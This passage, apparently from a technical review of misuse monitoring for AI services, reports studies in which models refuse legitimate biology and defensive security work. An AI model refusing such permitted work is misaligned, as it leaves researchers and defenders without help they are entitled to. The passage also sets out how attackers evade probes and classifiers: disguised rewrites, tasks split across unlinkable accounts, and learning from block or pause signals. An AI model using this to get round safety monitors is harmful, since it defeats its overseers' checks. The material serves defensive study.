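The training loss also weights each position in proportion to e^(z̄_t/τ), where the constant τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that paragraph. The weighting avoids this because positions with low scores have little effect on the loss, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange carries a heavy penalty.

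Averaging a probe's scores over a very long prompt can also hide a short harmful passage. If 100 harmful tokens in a prompt of 10,000 score 6 and the rest score −2, the average is −1.92, and the probe misses the passage. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) met this problem at Google DeepMind while developing probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). Some of their test prompts ran to about a million tokens.

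This table gives the error rates of three probes and of Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a monitor. For the last column, another Gemini model rewrote each attack to disguise it.

| Monitor | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
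| Selected probe, highest 10-token window | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

A probe that takes the highest moving average finds the harmful passage, but a long prompt gives it many more chances to raise a false alarm. It also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The selected probe learns which tokens in each window to weight most, which solves most of the long-prompt problem without training on long prompts. Training an attention-based probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

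None of these probes is safe against someone who rewrites a request to avoid detection. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### Two-stage cascades

A provider can use a cheap monitor on everything and keep an expensive one for suspicious exchanges. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first escalates a share e of exchanges, the average cost is

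C = c₁ + e·c₂.

The first stage can be fairly inaccurate, because a false alarm there costs only a second look.

Anthropic's first cascade was an intermediate design with two exchange classifiers. The first-stage model used about a third as much compute as the second, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. With c₂ = 1, the average compute per exchange is 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433, and the first stage accounts for 0.333 / 0.433, or about 77%, of that. Reducing the second stage's compute would therefore save little. The cascade wasn't the main reason the whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier, since Cunningham and colleagues attribute a threefold saving to the updated second-stage classifier alone.

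The final design replaces the first stage with an activation probe, which makes c₁ close to zero. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so the cost is about 0.055, roughly an eighth of 0.433. For an escalated exchange, the system combines the scores of the probe and of a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5:

z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier.

Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On the set of earlier attacks, the probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. However, the Haiku classifier receives only the exchanges that the probe escalates, so an attacker who can reliably fool the probe doesn't need to fool anything else in the cascade.

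OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage checks a conversation's topic. According to OpenAI, a fast classifier sends conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity to a "safety reasoner", a language model that is trained to apply the company's policy and can block a response. For higher-risk uses of GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations. If they indicate that harmful content may be coming, the service pauses the response while a separate check determines whether to block it or let it continue. OpenAI kept this arrangement for GPT-6 Astra but retrained the classifiers on the new model, because activation patterns differ between models.

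The pause makes the probe's mistakes less harmful, since a legitimate user gets a short delay instead of a refusal. But an attacker might infer from the pause that the response was nearly blocked.

Four private organisations tested Astra's safeguards and could see which stage had blocked a request. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, although the company's own automated searches found new ones, which it then patched. In a biology test by SecureBio, the protected model refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the first group and allowed 99% of the second.

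Kramár and colleagues at Google tested a cascade in which the probe decides clear cases alone and a language model decides the rest. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the cascade cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and had a slightly lower overall error, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. They report that their findings informed the misuse probes Google now runs in public versions of Gemini.

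### How much the red-teaming proves

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems by paying people to attack them. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got a system to answer at least six of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. FAR.AI requires the same share, 75%, for a universal jailbreak.

The 95% intervals in this table are calculated from the published counts, assuming every query had the same independent chance of success. Costs are relative to the old pair of filters.

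| System | Cost | Refusals of real traffic | Vulnerabilities and queries | Rate per million queries (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 | 18.7 (10.0–32.0) |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1–32.0) |
| First cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9–20.5) |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1–28.1) |

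The rates fall as the designs improve, but the intervals overlap heavily. At the old system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities, so finding only one could easily be luck. If the final system were as easy to break as the old one, a result at least this favourable would occur about 15% of the time. The corresponding probability is 25% for the exchange classifier and 11% for the first cascade.

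Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000. A difference this large in their favour would occur by chance about 4% of the time. This is moderate evidence that judging prompts and responses together helps, but the counts are too small to rank the three newer designs.

The real uncertainty is even larger because the queries are not independent. One person may send thousands of closely related ones. The rules also changed between tests. For the two cascades, Anthropic replaced half of the questions, gave participants sample questions with marking schemes, and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. The systems also protected different Claude models.

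Participants put an estimated 1,736 hours into attacking the final system, and its one vulnerability took 30 hours to find. None of their attacks got the system to answer all eight questions in even half the detail of an unprotected model. But bounty hunters are not the strongest attackers. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the first cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The automated black-box attack that Zhu and colleagues tested also got nearly all of its exchanges past an Anthropic classifier.

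The saving in computing power is far better established, since it doesn't depend on a handful of rare events. The final system needs about a twenty-ninth as much as the old pair of filters. The researchers also contrast its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the old design refused only 0.073% of real traffic. Compared with that version, the final system cut refusals by about a third, and it refused slightly more than either of the intermediate designs.

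### Setting the threshold

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, show how to choose a threshold that limits false alarms, using a method called risk control. Their monitor produces a safety score s_t at each step of a response and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold λ. The false-alarm risk is

R(λ) = Pr(s_t < λ at some step | the response is safe).

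The definition covers the whole response because each check is another chance for a false alarm. Gao calculates that ten independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would have a 40.1% chance of raising at least one false alarm. A streaming monitor may check one response hundreds of times, but consecutive scores are usually similar, so this chance grows more slowly than it would if the checks were independent.

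To set λ, the provider collects n harmless exchanges that resemble its future traffic and counts how many, k, each possible threshold would flag. For a target false-alarm rate ε, it picks the largest λ for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

With 999 harmless exchanges and a target of 1%, the threshold may flag up to nine of them. The added 1 corrects for the limited sample.

This rule keeps the false-alarm rate below the target on average over all the samples the provider might have collected, but an unlucky sample could still produce a bad threshold. A stricter version puts an upper confidence limit on the false-alarm rate and requires that limit to be below ε. With the same 999 exchanges and 95% confidence, an exact calculation allows four flags instead of nine, so the monitor misses more harmful exchanges.

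The strict version needs a minimum amount of data. Gao gives the number of independent harmless examples as

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε),

where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With δ = 5%, a 5% false-alarm rate takes 59 examples, a 1% rate takes 299, and the 0.05% at which Anthropic's final system operates would take about 6,000. At the minimum, the threshold has to sit at the most suspicious score in the harmless sample, which may be too extreme to catch much.

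A monitor can therefore rank exchanges well and still be of little use. In one of Gao's tests, AI agents read documents containing planted instructions, and a probe scored a randomly chosen unsafe attempt above a safe one 92% of the time. But with its threshold set for 5% false alarms, the probe detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

The guarantee also assumes that future harmless traffic resembles the calibration sample. In the same set of tests, thresholds meant to allow a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. By contrast, Anthropic calibrated its classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and all four systems refused less than that on real traffic.

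Google's researchers chose their thresholds by giving each kind of error a weight. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. The selected probe could therefore miss 42.5% of disguised attacks and still have an overall weighted error of only 2.64%.

Risk control can limit missed detections instead of false alarms, but that guarantee is much weaker against an attacker because it requires future harmful exchanges to resemble the ones in the calibration sample. An adaptive attacker deliberately looks for ones that don't. A well-chosen threshold also can't make up for a score that does a poor job of separating harmful exchanges from harmless ones. Schirmer and colleagues found that a monitor trained for the particular kind of harmful text in their test caught nearly all of it, while Llama Guard, a general-purpose guard model, caught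 less than 80% of the harmful conversations in another dataset. Both kept false alarms within the chosen limit.

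## Harm and copying spread over many requests

A monitor that judges one exchange at a time can miss an attack spread over many requests, each harmless on its own. A company may send a model millions of ordinary questions to copy it, and a criminal may split a forbidden task into parts that other customers request every day.

To detect an attack spread over many requests, a provider has to link those requests. Its threat model therefore has to state how well the provider can tell which accounts the same attacker controls, how long it keeps their requests, and how many accounts the attacker can open.

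### Copying a model through its interface

Model extraction means reproducing a model's abilities by querying it and learning from its answers. With language models, attackers usually use distillation, training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers legitimately distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The attacker wants the model's general abilities, so a routine question about medicine or grammar can be as useful as an unusual one.

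In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 exchanges per account. In June Anthropic told two US senators about another campaign, which it linked to Alibaba. That campaign used about 25,000 accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to a Taiwanese news report, 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). This averages about 26 exchanges per account per day. Some accounts were surely busier than others, but a legitimate customer could easily match that average.

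An attacker may also have thousands of accounts, and many people may send requests through the same account. A joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) on distillation by Chinese companies describes companies that spread their requests over cloud platforms, proxies and resellers, some of which hide information about the user. If a provider blocks one route, the requests automatically switch to another. The companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers.

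### A detector for extraction traffic

Thousands of queries sent to copy a model may differ as a group from normal traffic, even though no single query reveals the copying. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) look for this difference in windows of 1,500 queries, which can come from one account, several accounts or the whole service. They assume that the provider reads only the text of the queries and has a record of past ordinary queries that contains no attacks. The provider has no examples of attacks and doesn't know how the attacker chooses queries. The attacker needs many queries but can mix them with ordinary ones.

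The detector converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses a function k to score how similar two queries are. It then compares a set of ordinary queries, X, with the incoming window, Y:

MMD² = (average k within X) + (average k within Y) − 2 × (average k between X and Y).

If both sets come from the same source, the result is close to zero. If the averages were 0.3 within X, 0.6 within Y and 0.35 between them, the result would be 0.3 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.2.

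The provider sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from comparing ordinary sets with each other. It scores an incoming window by averaging 20 comparisons. Averaging reduces random variation, which is probably why the false-positive rate was far below the 5% expected from the threshold.

Liu and colleagues tested 14 pairings of extraction queries with ordinary ones, using four published extraction methods.

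| Share of extraction queries in the window | Windows flagged |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

The 0.3% is a share of windows, so it isn't comparable with a false-positive rate for single exchanges. A flag on a mixed window also doesn't identify which account is responsible.

The detector needs large windows when the attacker dilutes the traffic. When attack queries made up 10% of the traffic, it flagged 4.8% of 100-query windows, compared with 93.6% of 1,500-query windows. An account that sends 670 queries never fills the larger window, so the provider would have to pool queries from the right accounts. In the combined traffic of a large service, a copier's share would probably be far below 5%.

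An attacker who knew about the detector could evade it somewhat better. In one setting, Liu and colleagues chose extraction queries that resembled ordinary traffic, which cut detection at a 5% share from 84% to 70% but also cut the copied model's accuracy from 76% to 67%. Detection was still 100% at shares of 10% or more.

Contaminated records are a greater danger. When extraction queries made up 10% of the supposedly clean reference set, the detector flagged 94% of ordinary windows and none of the windows in which 10% of the queries came from an attacker. A provider that had unknowingly served someone copying its model for months could therefore treat the copying as normal.

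The ordinary windows in these tests came from the same sources as the reference queries. A hospital that sends thousands of medical questions to a general chat service might look like a copier, and the experiments don't measure how often that would happen.

### Making outputs less useful for training

An image service can make its outputs worse as training material instead of trying to detect copiers. *RAPID* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that first produce a compressed image and then use a decoder to turn it into pixels. It retrains the decoder so that its images look nearly the same to people but distort what a model learns from them. The method adds no delay. Earlier methods, which adjust each image separately, added between 4.5 seconds and two minutes per image in the same tests.

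The attacker in this threat model has black-box access to the service, can send unlimited queries and can train the copy in any way. The provider controls its own model but doesn't know how the attacker will train the copy. It doesn't need logs or need to know who owns which account, but every customer receives the altered images.

In one test, the attacker trained a copy on images of animal faces. The copy scored 3.10 on an automated measure of quality when the images were unprotected and 1.59 when they were protected. Compressing the protected images as JPEGs before training raised the score to 2.59. The score was 2.54 when only 20% of the training images came from the protected service.

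However, the attack was weak. The attacker's model scored 4.63 before any copying, so training on unprotected images had also made it worse. The same was true in 15 of the 16 combinations of service model and image type that Wang and colleagues tested. The score doesn't measure how well a copy imitates the service's style, which may be what the attacker wants. The attacker in these tests also collected images for only about 500 prompts, so the results are a poor guide to campaigns with millions of exchanges.

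### Harmful tasks divided into harmless parts

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which an attacker splits a task into parts, gets a strong model to answer each one, and combines the answers. Each part is harmless on its own, so the attacker needs no jailbreak. The paper assumes the attacker couldn't complete the task alone.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, show how much an attacker can gain by splitting a task across requests. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, solved none of a set of hard cybersecurity exercises by itself, but solved 37–40% when it could pass parts of the work to GPT-5.2, which never saw the whole task. They also cite a real operation against about thirty targets, in which attackers divided their work into innocent-looking tasks for Claude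 Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

A divided task is easiest for a provider to monitor when it stays within one conversation. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work and tested 17 monitor configurations. At a false-positive rate of 10%, most monitors flagged 78–96% of the divided tasks. But only 14–50% of the tasks were first flagged after the agent's first harmful step and before the attacker's goal was complete. Most of the other first flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

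Even a monitor that read only the agent's current message flagged 78% of the divided tasks, so many of the parts can't have been as harmless as intended. One model wrote nearly all the transcripts. None of the attackers in the main tests adapted to the monitor, so a careful attacker would probably be harder to catch.

If the attacker spreads the parts over several accounts, reading whole conversations is no longer enough. Brown and colleagues' monitor gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a group accumulates enough suspicion, a language model reads the most suspicious excerpts together and decides whether to refuse the current request.

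The researchers hid attacks in simulated traffic and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

| Ordinary conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Single conversation | 75.0% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | Single conversation | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.5% |

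Grouping helped at both densities, but both monitors did worse when harmful conversations were rarer. Such conversations would be rarer still in a real service. Among 27,200 ordinary conversations, a false-positive rate of 1.47% means about 400 wrongful refusals. An attacker could delay detection by changing file names or vocabulary so that related requests fell into different groups. After finding this weakness, Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to compare each request with several groups.

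### When accounts reveal nothing

Some attackers can use accounts that the provider cannot link. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes the worst case, in which the provider has no account information and must rely on the text of requests. Its monitor is trained to recognise fragments of the same harmful goal, and it searches the history of all requests for related fragments. In tests it caught more than 76% of harmful goals, with less than 0.2% false positives.

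A later paper with the same first author, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), is much more pessimistic. It points out that the provider may lack the information it needs, however well its monitor interprets the text. Suppose three new accounts each ask for a different piece of ordinary code. They may belong to three programmers or to one attacker who will combine the pieces offline, and the provider receives exactly the same requests in both cases.

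This sets a limit on any defence that uses only those requests. Blocking one necessary part is enough to stop an attack. Suppose that, for the least requested part, the service gets d ordinary requests for every one from the attacker. If the provider can't tell them apart, stopping the attack with probability r means refusing at least r × d ordinary requests on average. With a budget of B refusals, where B is no more than d, the lowest possible attack success rate is

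1 − B/d.

If d is 20 and the provider will accept one wrongful refusal, at least 95% of attacks succeed.

The researchers tested this on 91 programming tasks and 11,393 ordinary requests for the same functions. They compared ten policies, including no defence at all, and allowed each to refuse at most 1% of these matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. On kinds of task new to the defences, every policy within these limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt, and all of them succeeded if the attacker could retry once. One policy was given perfect information about which function each request would supply, but it could stop every attack only by refusing at least 22% of the matched requests.

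TwinGate blocked nothing at the setting chosen for this test, perhaps partly because it was trained on other kinds of harmful request. But the studies differ mainly in their ordinary traffic. In Brown and colleagues' work and the TwinGate paper, that traffic wasn't filled with innocent requests for the very things the attacker needed, so the monitors could benefit from resemblances that the later test removed. Nobody has measured how often real customers request the same parts as an attacker, and that rate largely determines which results a provider should expect.

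Recognisable accounts can help even in the hard case. If ordinary customers keep the same accounts while the attacker uses new ones, an ideal policy can stop all single-attempt attacks by refusing about 0.8% of the matched requests. If ordinary customers also use new accounts, the policy has to refuse 17.5%.

### How much an account limit helps

A provider can also make failure expensive by closing an account when the monitor flags it. In Aremu and colleagues' watermarking experiments, harmful responses evaded the keyed monitor 37% of the time when the attacker had practised on a surrogate. Suppose that the provider withholds every flagged response and closes the account, and that the attacker needs one harmful answer. With n accounts and independent attempts, the chance of success is

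1 − (1 − 0.37)ⁿ.

One account succeeds 37% of the time, and at least one of five succeeds about 90% of the time (1 − 0.63⁵). The table also shows that the simpler attack evaded the same monitor 68% of the time.

| Accounts | Evasion rate of 37% | Evasion rate of 68% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37% | 68% |
| 2 | 60% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The same rule of closing accounts hinders an attacker who needs many answers much more than one with a single question. At an evasion rate of 37%, each success comes with about 1.7 failures on average, so an attacker would lose about 170 accounts collecting 100 unflagged answers.

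Identity checks can keep the attacker's chance of success at 37%, either by limiting the attacker to one account or by letting the provider link the attacker's five accounts and close them all at the first flag. Checks that only raise the price of an account help less. At an illustrative $50 per false identity, one success would cost an average of $50 / 0.37, or about $135, which a company that can obtain 24,000 accounts could easily afford.

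The 90% figure holds only if the attempts are independent. If the attacker sends the same prompt from five accounts and gets the same response, a deterministic monitor gives the same verdict each time, so the other four accounts don't help. Attackers may also differ in skill. If half have a method that works 74% of the time and the other half have one that never works, the average success rate with one account is still 37%, but with five accounts only about 50% of attackers succeed.

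A formula that doesn't assume independence is

1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₙ),

where a₁ is the chance that the first attempt succeeds and each later a is the chance that an attempt succeeds after all the previous ones have failed. These chances can fall as the provider learns. Brown and colleagues found that people who tried to jailbreak their system reused variants of the same attack under different accounts, which made later attempts easier to recognise. They can also rise as the attacker learns. In a simulation by Sun, Zhao and colleagues, an attacker who never changed approach succeeded 47% of the time, while one who learned only from whether the service allowed or blocked each request reached 99%. The true figure for five accounts could therefore be above or below 90%, and a provider can find out only by testing attackers who carry what they learn from one account to the next.

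### The privacy cost of keeping logs

Any monitor that connects requests needs a record of them, including requests from customers who have done nothing wrong. Pramod and colleagues call monitoring a form of surveillance and treat false alarms as an ethical problem. On most of the models they tested, monitors flagged 28–48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. In a real service, these false alarms could send conversations to human reviewers.

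Comparing requests across accounts exposes more people's data. Brown and colleagues' monitor stores suspicious excerpts from many customers and uses one customer's excerpts to judge another's request. TwinGate doesn't need account data, but it still searches everyone's past requests. Removing account names doesn't make this history anonymous, because people mention their employers, families and illnesses in prompts.

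The provider must also decide how long to keep its records. The campaign that Anthropic linked to Alibaba lasted 45 days, so a provider that deleted records after 30 days would never have had records of the whole campaign at once. A patient attacker can also wait until old records are deleted. Keeping records longer makes slow attacks easier to find, but it also leaves more data that a thief or a court could obtain.

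Identity checks have a similar drawback, because they require customers to hand over documents or payment details and shut out people who can't or won't. Sun, Zhao and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, privacy-preserving credentials, which could let someone prove that they hold only one account without revealing who they are. The threat model should also specify whether an attacker could obtain an account with stronger privacy terms, such as Microsoft's exemption from storage for human review.

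## Blocking attacks without blocking ordinary users

A provider could stop every attack by refusing every request, so its threat model also has to limit the cost to legitimate users.

A provider wants to keep five quantities low. Missed harm is the damage from harmful responses that get through. Wrongful refusals are harmless exchanges that the service blocks. Lost answer quality is the drop in accuracy that some defences cause even when they block nothing. For example, Aremu and colleagues' watermark lowered a small model's accuracy on programming tasks by about two percentage points. Delay is the extra time a user waits, and computing cost is what the provider spends to run the monitor. The last three depend mostly on which monitor the provider chooses, but missed harm and wrongful refusals also depend on the threshold for blocking, which the provider can change at any time.

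### The curve traced by a threshold

Lowering a monitor's threshold raises both its true-positive rate, T, and its false-positive rate, F. Plotting T against F for every threshold gives the monitor's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A useful monitor's curve rises steeply at first, because the highest scores go disproportionately to harmful exchanges, and then flattens.

The table shows four points on the curve of a hypothetical monitor, on a day with 10 million exchanges, 100 of them harmful. The last two columns give weighted totals of misses and false alarms, with each false alarm counting as 1.

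| Threshold | T | F | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss counts as 1,000 | Cost if a miss counts as 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very high | 60% | 0.01% | 40 | 1,000 | 41,000 | 401,000 |
| High | 90% | 0.05% | 10 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 105,000 |
| Medium | 96% | 0.5% | 4 | 50,000 | 54,000 | 90,000 |
| Low | 98% | 2% | 2 | 200,000 | 202,000 | 220,000 |

The high threshold is best if a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, and the medium threshold is best if a miss is as bad as 10,000. Moving from high to medium prevents six misses but adds 45,000 false alarms, or 7,500 for each miss prevented.

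### The best threshold

Suppose that a share h of exchanges is harmful, that a miss costs M and that a false alarm costs A. The average cost per exchange is

L = hM(1 − T) + (1 − h)A·F.

Lowering the threshold slightly raises T by ΔT and F by ΔF. This saves hM·ΔT and costs (1 − h)A·ΔF, so it is worth doing as long as

ΔT / ΔF > (1 − h)A / (hM).

The best threshold is where the slope of the ROC curve equals the ratio of harmless to harmful exchanges, divided by the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful and a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, that slope is about 10. The provider should therefore keep lowering the threshold until an extra 0.1 percentage points of false positives brings less than one extra percentage point of detection.

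The same rule applies to a single exchange. If q is the probability that the exchange is harmful, blocking it is worthwhile when qM > (1 − q)A, or

q > A / (A + M).

Under the same assumptions, the provider should block anything with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful. However, a classifier's raw score may be a poor estimate of that chance. If half of the training examples were harmful, a score of 50% means that the text is no more typical of harmful exchanges than of harmless ones. In traffic where one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, text with that score has a 0.001% chance of being harmful. Even a score of 99.9% corresponds to a chance of only about 1%.

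The formula is exact, but its inputs are mostly guesses. Providers don't know how much harmful traffic they miss, and a tenfold error in h changes the required slope tenfold. M should be the harm that a block would prevent, which is small if the attacker can get the same answer elsewhere. The formula is still useful because a provider must state how many wrongful refusals it would accept to stop one harmful answer in order to use it.

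### When harm is rare

Suppose that two other monitors each catch 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges in that day's 10 million. One has a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the share of real traffic that Anthropic's latest published classifier system refused. The other has a rate of 0.38%, the increase in refusals that the company reported for an earlier version. The share of flags that are correct is

hT / (hT + (1 − h)F).

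The first monitor raises about 5,000 false alarms, so 90 of its 5,090 flags (1.8%) are correct. The second raises about 38,000, so 0.24% of its flags are correct. For half its flags to be correct, either monitor could flag no more than one harmless exchange in about 111,000.

Automatic blocking can still make sense at these rates. The first monitor wrongly blocks about 56 exchanges for each harmful one it stops, and the second about 420. Either number might be acceptable if the harmful exchanges would help someone build a biological weapon, but far too high if they are merely rude.

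Human review is harder to justify. An analyst who spends five minutes on each flag can review 96 in an eight-hour day, so the first monitor would need about 53 analysts and the second about 397. They would spend nearly all their time reading innocent people's conversations. A second automatic check can reduce this work. If it confirmed 90% of the correct flags and only 1% of the false alarms, 131 of the first monitor's flags would remain, and 62% of them would be correct. A real second check would probably do worse, because its errors would overlap with the first monitor's.

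Account bans need much stronger evidence than a single flag. With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, a customer who sends 1,000 harmless requests has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. Requiring three flags before a ban reduces that chance to 1.4%. But the errors are not independent, since some people's ordinary work resembles what the monitor is built to detect. If the monitor wrongly flags 2% of a virologist's requests, 1,000 requests will produce about 20 flags, and any rule that counts flags will ban the virologist long before most attackers.

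### Wrongful refusals in biology

A low average refusal rate can hide a high rate for one profession. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a researcher's post, gives an example from September. The question was how a soap-like plant compound helps to remove human DNA from patients' samples, which makes it easier to sequence the microbes in them. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and four leading open-weight models answered, and an expert in the method gave the two best answers, both from open-weight models, 85%. This is a single question, but it shows that a researcher who is refused can easily get an answer from another model.

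Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) measured the problem more systematically in *RefusalBench*. They wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each, changing little except the target. The benign version uses a human protein, the borderline version uses one from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use version uses a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. They sent each prompt five times to 19 models. Across all the models, 20% of responses to benign prompts were refusals, and another 18% were hedged or incomplete.

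The researchers scored each model with Youden's J, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. They counted refusals of dual-use prompts as true positives and refusals of benign prompts as false positives. They also calculated J using 15 plainly harmful prompts in place of the dual-use ones.

| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J | J with plainly harmful prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
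| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.298 | 0.421 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 | 0.922 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 | 0.085 |

Kimi refused more than any other model but barely distinguished benign prompts from dual-use ones. Gemini looks poor in one column and excellent in the other. Which column matters depends on whether the dual-use prompts should be refused, which is debatable because they still have a legitimate research purpose.

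Weidener and colleagues call the change from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 a regression because refusals of benign requests more than doubled and detection did not improve. The added refusals clearly hinder researchers. But the test could not have shown better detection, because Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt. The test also included no disguised requests, where a stricter filter might have helped.

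J is also a strange guide for a real service because it gives the miss rate and the false-alarm rate equal weight. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, this means treating a miss as 99,999 times as bad as a false alarm. In the table's invented figures, J is highest at the low threshold, which produces 200,000 false alarms.

A larger test found far fewer wrongful refusals. For *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts write 398 prompts that a model should refuse when they come from the general public and 144 that it should answer. Most of the 52 models tested answered over 98% of the harmless prompts. The exceptions were mainly Anthropic's most protected models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the dangerous prompts, more than any other model, but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. Its wrongful refusals clustered in risky subjects, such as virology and biosafety,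 rather than in biology generally.

The two studies disagree sharply about particular models. GPT-5.5 refused more than half of the benign protein-design prompts but answered about 98% or more of the harmless prompts in Marshall and colleagues' larger test. One likely reason is that the harmless prompts in the larger test were generally shorter and more conceptual, while the protein-design tasks asked for detailed methods. That difference can't fully explain the results for Kimi K2.6, which refused nearly everything in one study and under 30% of the dangerous prompts in the other. The services the researchers used to access the model, or how they scored empty responses, may have contributed. A wrongful-refusal rate for "biology" therefore means little without a description of the questions.

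AI agents that carry out whole analyses face more refusals than tests with short questions suggest. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and agent software on 61 routine tasks from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones, and many combinations refused legitimate work at least as often as concealed hazards. The most common cause of refusal was the provider's filter, which acted before the agent began to reason. Agents with room to reason showed some potential to identify more of the real threats, which supports using a fast filter to select requests for closer review instead of refusing them.

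### Wrongful refusals in security work

Computer security has a similar problem, because defenders study the same tools that attackers use. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused or evaded 12.2% of them. The rate was 43.8% for requests about hardening systems against attack and 34.3% for those about analysing malware, but the models did not refuse any requests for help with reading logs.

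Models refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned the competition or the student's defensive role, compared with 11.6% of the others. When Campbell and colleagues removed those statements from the same prompts, the rate fell to 13.7%, so these claims of authorisation seem to have caused some of the refusals. This behaviour is defensible because anyone can claim to be authorised, and attackers often do, but it means that honest defenders need a way to prove their authorisation outside the prompt.

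The models in that study are old, so current rates may be very different. But providers still face the same pressure. The classifier that Anthropic trained to end the suspension of Claude Fable 5 also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

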